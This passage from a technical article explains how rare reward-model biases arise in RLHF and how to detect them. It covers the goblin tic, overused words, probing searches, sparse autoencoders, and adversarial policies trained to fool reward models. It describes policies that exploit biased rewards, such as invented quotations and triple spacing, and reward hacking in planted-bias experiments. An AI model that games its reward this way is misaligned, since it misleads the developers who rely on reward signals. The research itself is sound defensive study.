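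The instructions partly explained the habit, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. It compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out: it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

That signal applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked both settings during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The odds formula would give this result if the model had learned a single general tendency to use creature words, because the same multiplier would apply everywhere. The absolute effect would be largest where the words were already most common.

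Reusing the model's outputs as training data probably made the habit more common. When developers add responses from reinforcement learning to the data for supervised fine-tuning, the next model learns the habit by imitation, even without a reward. OpenAI found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

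OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

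OpenAI does not say whether the reward signal came from a trained reward model, or how often creature words appeared in any data behind it, so the case can't show that the habit started with a few preference pairs. It is still good evidence that optimisation can spread a word well beyond the setting where it was rewarded.

### "Delve" and other overused words

Human feedback may also explain why words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 such words and found no evidence that the model's architecture or training text was responsible. Their evidence on human feedback was mixed. ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable than human ones for a version of Llama 2 with fine-tuning and RLHF, but the two were about equally predictable for the base version.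 An online experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because people had become wary of "delve".

In a more direct follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had Llama 3.2 versions from before and after preference training continue 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, an increase of more than 8,300%. That percentage is very imprecise, because 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in a corpus of 2.3 million words. They then built 30 pairs of abstracts with similar length and content, in which one abstract had many of the words that had increased and the other had few. Raters chose the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

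A preference this slight could cause an increase this large if β were low enough. If one word were responsible for the whole preference, its weight would be ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.1. At β = 0.1, training would multiply the word's odds by 2.6. An increase as large as that of "nuanced" would need a β of about 0.02, which is low but not absurd, since Zhang and colleagues started one of their training methods at 0.01.

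But the raters didn't like "nuanced". They chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained the word, against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to the raters, as "delve" did. The people who judged Llama's training data may also have had different tastes, or another part of the training may have caused the increase, since the two versions of Llama differ in more than preference training.

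Wu, Li and colleagues reviewed the research up to October 2026 in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). They consider the mechanism behind the overused words unsettled, and there are few comparable measurements for the newest models. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the explanation from words to a construction in which a writer corrects a phrase for emphasis, but acknowledges that this is an inference. Preference training is a plausible cause of word overuse, but nobody has traced any of these words from specific preference pairs through a reward model to a policy.

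### Features the policy never tries

Wang and colleagues, who found the "Hope this helps!" preference by searching for biases in a reward model, caution that a policy may not learn every bias they found, because some of the favored text may be very unlike anything the policy would write. For example, the reward model gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words, which a language model almost never produces.

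The formula supports them up to a point, because it multiplies the starting odds, so a response with zero probability stays at zero however high its score. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the same limitation as β approaches zero, where the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the starting policy can produce. A language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, but a small enough probability has the same effect. On one batch of prompts that Wang and colleagues used during their search, triple spacing raised the score by 0.41 points on average. At β = 0.1, that would multiply its odds by about 60, so triple spacing that started in one response in a million would end up in about one in 17,000.

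Training may also stop long before the optimum. Let θ be the log-odds of the phrase, θ₀ their starting value and f the phrase's current frequency. If training moves θ in small steps up the slope of the objective, then

dθ/dt = f(1 − f) · (w − β(θ − θ₀))

At the start, the factor f(1 − f) is 0.00025. A feature already in half of all responses would spread about 370 times as fast, even with a weight of only 0.41. The phrase spreads faster as it becomes more common, so a run can look normal for a long time before the phrase's frequency rises quickly.

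This equation averages over all possible responses, but an actual run learns only from the responses the policy writes. If the policy writes a group of 8 responses to each of 60,000 prompts, about 120 of those groups would include the phrase. For a feature that starts in one response in ten million, the expected number of groups is 0.05, so it would never appear in most runs. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that when the starting policy does little better than chance at producing a response, making that response more likely may take exponentially many training steps.

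Two experiments suggest that rarity can keep a policy from exploiting a biased reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in the rewards for several training runs, and in two of them the policy did not exploit the bias. One reward favored a polite closing tone in instruction-following tasks, similar to the invented example, and the other favored rigid formatting in answers to medical questions. Both behaviors were uncommon in their settings. The paper argues that the policy did not discover them in time and would have needed much longer training, but it did not test this by training for longer.

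*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) simulated a task in which the policy had to learn to switch actions after its own failures. It found a threshold in the number of groups of attempts likely to contain a success with the new action. Past that threshold the policy adopted the new action and applied it widely; otherwise it kept its old behaviour. Near the threshold the outcome depended on luck, so a single run that shows no problem is weak evidence that a bias is harmless.

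Wang and colleagues' caution therefore holds when β·ln(1/f) is well above the bonus, or when the run is too short for the policy to sample the feature by chance. It applies less to a short, ordinary phrase than to triple spacing, because a phrase needs only a few likely words in a row. It may also fail when something else makes the feature more common, such as a playful system prompt or fine-tuning on an earlier model's outputs.

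A developer needs many samples to rule out a feature in advance. A phrase that appears in 1 in 4,000 responses would be missing from a sample of 500 about 88% of the time, and the developer would need about 12,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

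## Why counts, accuracy scores and benchmarks miss rare features

A developer wants to catch a reward model's preference for "Hope this helps!" before training a policy on it. The usual checks are counting wins in the preference data, measuring accuracy on held-out pairs, and running a benchmark. Their results depend heavily on how many pairs contain the phrase, but the reward model's optimal weight for the phrase does not.

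### Counting wins

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test for words that give away the answer in a language dataset. Their premise is that when a task requires understanding language, no single word should predict the label on its own. Suppose n examples contain a word, a share p̂ of them have a certain label, and an uninformative word would have a share p₀. Then

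z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

measures the word's departure from p₀ in standard errors.

For preference pairs, p₀ is 0.5, n is the number of pairs in which exactly one response has the feature, and p̂ is the share of those pairs that the response with the feature wins. Responses with the phrase won 30 of 40 pairs, so z = 0.25/0.079 ≈ 3.2. That would be strong evidence if the developer had suspected this phrase in advance. A developer without a particular phrase in mind has to test thousands, and among 10,000 phrases that each appear in 40 pairs and have no effect on which response wins, about 11 would be in the winning response 30 or more times by chance.

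The Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of such flukes by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 10,000 candidates and a 1% overall error rate, the threshold for each phrase is one in a million. A test for both favored and disfavored phrases then requires a z of about 4.9. Gardner and colleagues test in one direction only, which would lower the requirement to 4.75. At a win share of 0.75, z is half the square root of the number of pairs, so a phrase would need about 96 pairs to reach 4.9.

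| Candidate features tested | z needed | Pairs needed at a 75% win share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 27 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 61 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 96 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.7 | 132 |

With only 40 pairs, the phrase would have to win 36 to pass. The five-pair variant can't pass, because even a phrase that wins every time needs at least 24 pairs.

A feature can fail the test and still get a large weight. The test checks whether a feature's win share is too far from 50% to be luck, but training fits the lucky wins along with the rest. In the one-feature model, all 11 lucky phrases would get a weight of at least 1.10. By contrast, a feature that differs in all 80,000 pairs would pass with a win share of just 50.9%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.03.

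Larger datasets make more of these tilts detectable. Gardner and colleagues model biased data collection as a person who discards examples where a feature appears with the "wrong" label, each with probability r. The feature's expected win share is then 1/(2 − r), so a share of 0.75 corresponds to discarding two out of every three losses. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged but increases z in proportion to the square root of n. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by how the two sentences relate logically, a random 24% of the data had far fewer words with significant tilts than the full set.

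With 192,000 pairs from the same source, "Hope this helps!" would be expected to reach 96 pairs, which would meet the threshold. Phrases less than half as common would still fall below it.

Ranking the candidates instead of testing them doesn't solve the problem. A ranking by win share puts phrases that appeared once and won first, which is why earlier researchers used arbitrary frequency cutoffs. A ranking by z favors common words with weak associations. Such words do affect predictions. When Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI, the words with the highest z raised the probability of their associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the words with the lowest z did. But their test excluded words that appeared fewer than 20 times.

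### Held-out accuracy

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. If the model gives a bonus to a particular phrase, the bonus can affect accuracy only on pairs where one response contains the phrase and the other doesn't. If such pairs make up 0.05% of the data (a difference rate of 0.0005), the bonus can change accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. A held-out set of 2,000 pairs would contain one such pair on average, and more than a third of the time it would contain none.

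The most that the phrase could contribute to held-out accuracy is much smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter reward model with five random seeds. The standard deviation of its overall score was 0.7 points on one benchmark and 0.8 on another, around 15 times the phrase's maximum contribution.

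A huge held-out set would measure the effect precisely, but it would probably make the bonus look good. If the held-out pairs come from the same source, the response with the phrase will also win about 75% of the time in them. If the rest of the score left those pairs tied, the bonus would raise accuracy on them from 50% to 75%, or by 0.0125 points over the whole set. A developer who removed the bonus would then see accuracy fall.

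Fresh pairs of responses from the policy would be more informative, because how often the two responses differ in using the phrase changes as the phrase spreads. Once half of the policy's responses contain the phrase, only one of two independent responses to the same prompt will contain it half the time. Once 94% contain it, this happens only 11% of the time. The developer would need to collect new judgments partway through training, after the policy has already learned to use the phrase.

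### Benchmarks test the styles they name

Benchmarks can avoid the bias in held-out labels by using responses whose correctness is known. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is designed to measure whether reward models can detect small errors and ignore style. In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence that mentions quantum superposition and 4.47 to a version that wrongly mentions entanglement instead. Adding a clause to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

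The benchmark covers chat, code, math and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so the reward model can't succeed just by recognizing a stronger model's style. The original responses are detailed and use Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make a plain version, then summarize that to make a concise one. In the chat portion, the correct responses average 423 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the original style, 351 in the plain style and 40 in the concise style.

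Each prompt then has three correct and three incorrect responses, which make nine comparisons:

| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The Hard split measures how often a reward model rates the correct response higher when the incorrect one is longer or has more formatting. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average of the nearly 40 models tested in 2024, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, so it rated the incorrect response higher in more than half of the Hard comparisons. The 9-billion-parameter model in *Patterning in Practice* shows the same pattern, with 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4%.

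A bias toward short, plain answers would also raise a model's Hard score, so a high score is not enough to show that the model ignores style. A model that ignores style should score about the same on Hard and Easy, but SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on Hard and 57.5% on Easy.

RM-Bench doesn't reveal a preference for "Hope this helps!" because it isn't designed to create comparisons in which only one response has the phrase. In the chat portion, the incorrect answers are copies of the correct ones with errors inserted, so a sign-off would probably appear in both and its effect on their scores would cancel out. A developer could add a fourth style that ends with the phrase, but would first have to suspect that the reward model favors it.

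Liu and colleagues found that reward models with higher Hard accuracy on chat produced policies with less style bias. They measured that bias using length and Markdown too, so the result is weak evidence about other habits.

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, includes sections on safety, math and following instructions. Guessing scores 25%, as in a choice among four responses, instead of 50%. This makes it useful for finding broad flaws and for checking whether debiasing has damaged other abilities. Having more responses per prompt helps only a little in detecting a bias toward a rare phrase. If one response in 4,000 ends with the phrase, about one set of four in 1,000 contains it, so the reward model's bonus for the phrase could change the score by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

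### Finding features without naming them

A developer can also use a program to find candidate features. One such program is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that breaks another model's representation of a text into parts that people can interpret.

A model represents a text as a long list of numbers, x, in which each number usually mixes many properties. An SAE learns a set of patterns d₁ to d_M, each a list of the same length as x, and approximates x as a weighted sum:

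x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M·d_M

An encoder computes the strengths z, and a common design keeps only the largest few and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation. Because only a few patterns can contribute to any one text, each often comes to represent something recognizable, such as a topic or a tone. A pattern together with its strength is called a unit. Researchers also steer models by changing a unit's strength while the model runs.

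Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply SAEs to preference data. They convert both responses in a pair to lists of numbers with a text-embedding model, subtract one list from the other, and train an SAE on the differences. The SAE has 32 units, about 4 of which are active for any pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a unit is strongly active and describes what separates the responses. A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues discard the unit if the results don't match its activity. Finally, they use logistic regression to estimate how each unit relates to the judges' choices, holding length constant.

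The analysis covered seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the units achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. In a dataset where judges had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four most active units, compared with 33% for four inactive units.

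The method found preferences that a developer might not have thought to test. In votes from Chatbot Arena, refusing the user's request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. A reward model trained on those votes scored only 8.9% on the safety section of RewardBench 2, far below chance. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the refusal unit was most active, the score rose to 46.2%, and performance on the other sections did not measurably change. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, one unit represents generic closing questions such as "Anything else?", which resemble the invented sign-off and raised the win rate by 8 percentage points.

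The closing-question unit is active in 9% of pairs, though, and the refusal unit in 16%. "Hope this helps!" differs in 0.05%.

### How common a feature must be to get its own unit

SAEs have no fixed minimum frequency for the features they can learn, but these SAEs are much too small for such a rare phrase. With 4 of 32 units active per pair, the average unit is active in 12.5% of pairs. The rarest unit that Movva and colleagues list, for ignoring an instruction to answer with a single word, is active in about 1% of pairs, which is 20 times the phrase's difference rate. With the same number of active units per pair, an SAE would need 8,000 units for the average one to be as rare as the phrase.

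Movva and colleagues tried SAEs with up to 128 units. The share of units that were both distinct and accurately described fell from 39% with 32 units to 29% with 128, and predictions of the judges' choices did not improve. They therefore kept 32, which makes sense for summarizing a dataset. But predictive performance, like held-out accuracy, is a poor guide when looking for rare features, because a unit devoted to the phrase could improve predictions in only one pair out of 2,000. Larger SAEs did find more distinct features. On one dataset, the number rose from 24 with 32 units to 72 with 128.

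Whether a feature gets a unit depends on both its frequency and its effect on the representation. An SAE is trained to reduce squared error, so the benefit of a unit is roughly the feature's frequency multiplied by the square of its effect. In Chatbot Arena, the Markdown unit is active in 45% of pairs, 900 times as often as the phrase differs in the invented example. If the phrase also changes the embedding only a tenth as much as Markdown does, the benefit of a unit for Markdown is 90,000 times as large.

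*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for a sparse autoencoder unit representing purple underparts in a collection of bird photographs. Very few of the birds have them, and none of the four images retrieved for the best-matching unit showed any. The paper attributes this to the autoencoder having too little training signal to learn a separate unit.

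Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss rare features partly because they learn them slowly, just as a reward model is slow to learn the phrase's weight. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that ordinary gradient descent learns a feature's pattern more slowly when the feature is rarely active. They rescale the updates and prove that rare and common features then have the same local learning rate. Their SAE detected rare features in synthetic data with few misses or false alarms. On a language model's internal states, its features kept improving as the number of units rose from 16,000 to 524,000, while the other SAEs they tested mostly leveled off. They did not test it on preference data, where it would still have only 40 pairs from which to learn the phrase.

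Training the SAE on a large body of ordinary text could get around this shortage, because friendly sign-offs are common there. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on a pretrained SAE with more than 60,000 units. An SAE that large may well have a unit for sign-offs, but it brings back the problem of testing many candidates. With 60,000 candidates, a feature that wins 75% of its pairs needs about 110 pairs to pass the corrected test, and the phrase has only 40. With 32 candidates and a 5% error rate, 40 pairs would put the phrase right at the threshold, but a small SAE is unlikely to have a unit for it.

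In the same paper, a language model describes each unit by reading the RM-Bench passages that activate it. If a unit responded only to a sign-off that never appears in RM-Bench, the model would have no passages to base a description on. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method by Findeis and others, does not need units. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes reasons for the choices. The model could notice the sign-off in a single pair, but the method then groups and ranks the proposed reasons, and one that applies to 40 pairs in 80,000 is unlikely to rank high.

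### Comparing sources

A feature that passes every statistical test may still be a genuine sign of quality. One way to check is to compare sources of data, since a spurious feature may win in one source and not in another, while a real advantage should hold up in both. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study this idea mathematically, using linear relationships and normally distributed data. They show that if the spurious features behave the same way in every source, it can be impossible to separate them from real ones even with unlimited data. When their behavior does differ, the amount of data needed in one version of the model is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the data needed.

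Zhou and colleagues also prove that exhaustive search can solve some cases that no fast algorithm can, assuming a related search problem is hard. For a fixed phrase, this matters less than the shortage of examples, because a developer can check any one phrase with a text search. Suppose 20 of the phrase's 40 pairs come from each of two sources, and the response with the phrase wins 18 in one and 12 in the other. The gap is 30 percentage points but only about 2.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence for one phrase picked out of thousands.

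Movva and colleagues found that real preference datasets disagree about flippant jokes, which raise a response's win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF. For each feature, they excluded from this comparison any dataset where it appeared in fewer than 5% of pairs, a cutoff 100 times the phrase's difference rate.

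## Finding rare biases by probing the reward model

A developer who suspects that a reward model favors "Hope this helps!" can add the phrase to the end of a few hundred ordinary answers and measure how much the scores change. The two versions of each answer differ only in the phrase. Because the developer creates these comparisons, the test works equally well whether the phrase appeared in only one of the two answers in 40 training pairs or in 40,000.

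Wang and colleagues measured a real preference for this phrase in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. When three language models each added it to answers about Python debugging, the average score rose by 0.88, 0.93 and 0.96 points. Two of these averages have a 95% margin of error of 0.10 points, compared with about 0.7 for the weight estimated from 40 pairs in the invented example. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.9-point bonus gives an answer with the phrase a 71% chance of beating the same answer without it.

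Probing removes the shortage of examples, but a person or program still has to propose features to test, and most of the effort in these methods goes into that step.

### What counts as a bias

Wang and colleagues define a bias with two averages over counterfactual pairs. For a feature A,

R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half

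The reward model is biased toward a feature A if it favors A (R(A) > 0) and the judge disfavors A (J(A) < 0.5). The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model used in place of human judges.

They also considered comparing the scores of naturally occurring answers with and without the feature, but didn't use this definition because answers with a rare feature can be very hard to sample.

The condition on J excludes features that are merely useless. "Hope this helps!" raises the reward by almost a point, but it doesn't count as a bias because the judge preferred responses containing it exactly 50% of the time with all three editing models.

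### Proposing and testing candidates

The search handles one topic at a time because a reward model may favor a feature in only one kind of conversation. Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models write user prompts for each. Six open language models answered the prompts, and the reward model under test, Skywork-V2-8B, scored the answers. Skywork-V2-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time.

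Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposed features that might explain the differences in score. Wang and colleagues reversed the scores first, so the model had to find what the worst answers had in common. This steered it toward features that people would dislike.

The search merges similar proposals and aims to start with 64 candidates. GPT-5 mini edits sampled answers to add each feature while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model and the judge compare the two versions. The search keeps about 16 candidates that best combine a high R with a low J. A language model writes four variations of each, and the cycle repeats. Over five rounds, the search tests about 320 candidates per topic.

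Wang and colleagues then validated the remaining candidates on new prompts, using three editing models from different companies. A candidate passed if the results for both the reward model and the judge were significant after a Bonferroni correction. They also removed duplicates by hand, along with features that people wouldn't mind. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were significant at the 1% level for both the reward model and the judge. For this test, results from at least two of the three editing models had to agree.

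| Feature and topic | Average change in score, by editing model | Judge prefers it | Share of ordinary answers with it | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words (political opinions) | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% | 0.0% | Yes |
| Uncited quotation from a named official (made-up events) | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% | 1.6% | Yes |
| Opening that promises "objective analysis" (political opinions) | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36–41% | 0.4% | Yes |
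| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed (conspiracy theories) | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% | 6.0% | Yes |
| "Hope this helps!" (Python debugging) | +0.88 to +0.96 | 50% | 0.0% | No |

Four of the ten confirmed biases involved features that appeared in fewer than 2% of the ordinary answers, so the search can find biases even when the feature is rare in a model's output.

A confirmed description of a bias may still be too narrow. After finding the preference for uncited quotations, Wang and colleagues tested the broader feature of invented details about the made-up event. It raised the score by 2.52 points, about twice as much as the quotations did, and the judge preferred it only 16% of the time. A developer who trained the reward model to ignore invented quotations might leave most of the underlying problem unfixed.

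### From one typo to triple spaces

The preference for triple spaces surprised Wang and colleagues the most, and they traced how the search arrived at it. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, which led to the first candidate in the line:

| Round | Feature | Change in score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
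| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the reward model's score, so a search that kept only features that raised it would have dropped this line immediately. The search probably kept it because the judge penalized typos and doubled words so heavily that they counted as good candidates on the second measure.

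The effect depends heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised the score by 2.37 points when users wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed, and lowered it by 3.68 when they wanted a workplace email. The average change was positive in 13 topics and negative in 7. Across all 20, the average was only about 0.07 points, so a test on a general mix of prompts could easily have missed the effect. Adding lists likewise had almost no effect on a broad mix of prompts (+0.02) but raised scores by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides.

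A single fixed weight, like the one in the lone-phrase model, can't produce an effect that changes sign between topics, so the reward model must combine the spacing with something else about the conversation.

The triple-space case shows that a reward model can favor something language models almost never write. But Wang and colleagues don't report how often triple spaces appeared in the reward model's training data, so we can't tell whether the bias came from a handful of preference pairs.

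### Rarity returns in the first step

To find out what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases. They took an ordinary reward model and added a fixed bonus to its scores for one of three features: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, or lists. They subtracted the same amount in the copy that served as the judge, and added random noise to both. Then they checked whether the first step, in which a language model reads scored answers, proposed the planted feature.

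Probing often found the bias, even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. How common the feature was in the sampled answers mattered much more. The success rate was highest when many answers had the feature and many lacked it, and fell as the feature became very rare or very common. Each measured rate comes from only ten attempts, so the exact shape of this relationship is uncertain.

The first step therefore has the same problem that probing was meant to avoid. A phrase that ends 1 in 4,000 answers will usually be missing from the sample, and if it appears only once, a language model could easily overlook it.

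Mutation partly avoids this problem, because a variation doesn't have to appear in any sample. For example, the search reached triple spaces in three steps from a typo, so no sampled answer had to contain them. When Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tested 320 candidates, five rounds of mutation worked best, three rounds came second, and a single large batch came last. They ran each version only once, so this result is suggestive at best. Mutation also needs a nearby starting point. A search could plausibly get from "Ends with a friendly remark" to "Hope this helps!", but it would need many more steps if it started from headers and lists.

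### Searching without a list of candidates

For very short texts, a developer can score every possible one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens and the Gemma models about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

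This test covers rare tokens as thoroughly as common ones. One reward model scored "sonder", a word coined in 2012, at 4.22, close to the 4.56 it gave its top answer, "LOVE". Several models gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect this is because such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data.

Christian and colleagues also found that, contrary to the "sonder" result, more frequent words generally scored higher. This held in at least seven of the ten models for each of three similar questions. When they controlled for how positive the words are, the effect weakened for the two positive questions but not for "the worst thing ever". They suggest that the preference for frequent words comes from the pretrained language models on which the reward models are built. If so, an odd preference such as the one for triple spaces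 could also have come from pretraining rather than from preference pairs.

Scoring every possible response quickly becomes impossible as responses get longer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives 16 billion two-token sequences and about 3 × 10²⁰ four-token sequences, which are roughly the length of "Hope this helps!". The score for a one-word response also doesn't show how much that word would add to the score of a full response.

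Other searches generate complete responses that the reward model misscores. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) generates good answers with low scores using a policy trained to give good answers. At each step, the method considers the policy's five most likely tokens and picks one that keeps the reward low while still reading fluently. To generate bad answers with high scores, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that keep the reward high. In one example, a proper refusal full of stray capitals and misspellings scored −1.2, while the rejected answer from the original pair, which complied with the harmful request, scored 2.1.

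This search doesn't need a list of suspected features, but it only covers text that is likely under the policy. It could find a sign-off, but triple spaces would almost never be among the five most likely tokens. When Pathmanathan and Huang considered ten or more tokens, they found more failures among bad answers, but the text became less readable. The method also finds examples of failures but not their causes, so a developer would still have to compare many examples to work out that capital letters were the problem.

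Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, go further and train a policy to fool the reward model. (This is unrelated to adversarial heads.) The policy's reward is

R₁ − λ·R₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is between 8 and 12. The formula applies only when R₁ exceeds the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. The policy therefore looks for responses that the first model likes and the second strongly dislikes.

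Human judges agreed that the responses were worse than the alternatives in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger Nemotron model to text without punctuation.

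Relying on a second reward model is a serious limitation for rare features. Suppose both models learned from the same 80,000 pairs, and both give "Hope this helps!" a bonus of 1.10 points. With λ = 10, adding the phrase would change the policy's reward by 1.10 − 11.0 = −9.9 points, so the policy would learn to avoid it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss flaws that all the reward models share. Flaws that come from the training data are especially likely to be shared, so the second model should be trained on different pairs.

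### Explaining individual scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. The explainer reads both responses and names several features, each of which has to pass two tests. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's score. The paper then uses DPO to train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass both tests over ones that don't.

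For one reward model, this raised the share of explanations passing both parts from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without special training. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass. The 48% rate is clearly better, but more than half of the explanations still fail.

He and colleagues looked for biases by applying the explainer to 50 pairs. They summarized the results as six features, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's details and sounding more decisive than the content justifies. All six are broad habits, as expected from such a small sample, because a phrase that differs in 0.05% of pairs has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in any of the 50.

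### Retraining on the failures

Three of these groups also trained reward models on what they found, a form of training on counterfactual or generated pairs.

Pathmanathan and Huang took the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, generated misleading versions of both responses, and added the ones that fooled the reward model to the training data, with correct labels. This enlarged one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and tested it on responses with added verbosity, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. In the version published in 2026, they report an average improvement in robustness of 35–45%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs, these differences could be noise. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs alone reduced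 accuracy on the second dataset much more, to 51.5%, which is barely better than guessing.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an adversarial response as the rejected one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. The score on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose from 83.3 to 84.0, and policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. Adding many more adversarial pairs made the policies worse, possibly because the examples were too similar. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

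He and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, because they also fine-tuned each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. For the targeted data, they kept the chosen response and added one of the six features to the rejected response.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
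| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced at least 60% of the improvement for all three models. The targeted pairs made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench, except for the Skywork model, which hardly improved on either. Without the comparison to ordinary data, a developer would have credited the whole gain to finding the biases. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, changed by less than two points.

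He and colleagues, unlike Pathmanathan and Huang, fine-tuned existing reward models on the new pairs alone without ruining the models. This may be because their pairs are ordinary human comparisons with a small edit, while many of Pathmanathan and Huang's pairs contain strange text.

None of the three groups measured whether retraining removes a preference for a feature as rare as "Hope this helps!".

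### Edits that change more than the feature

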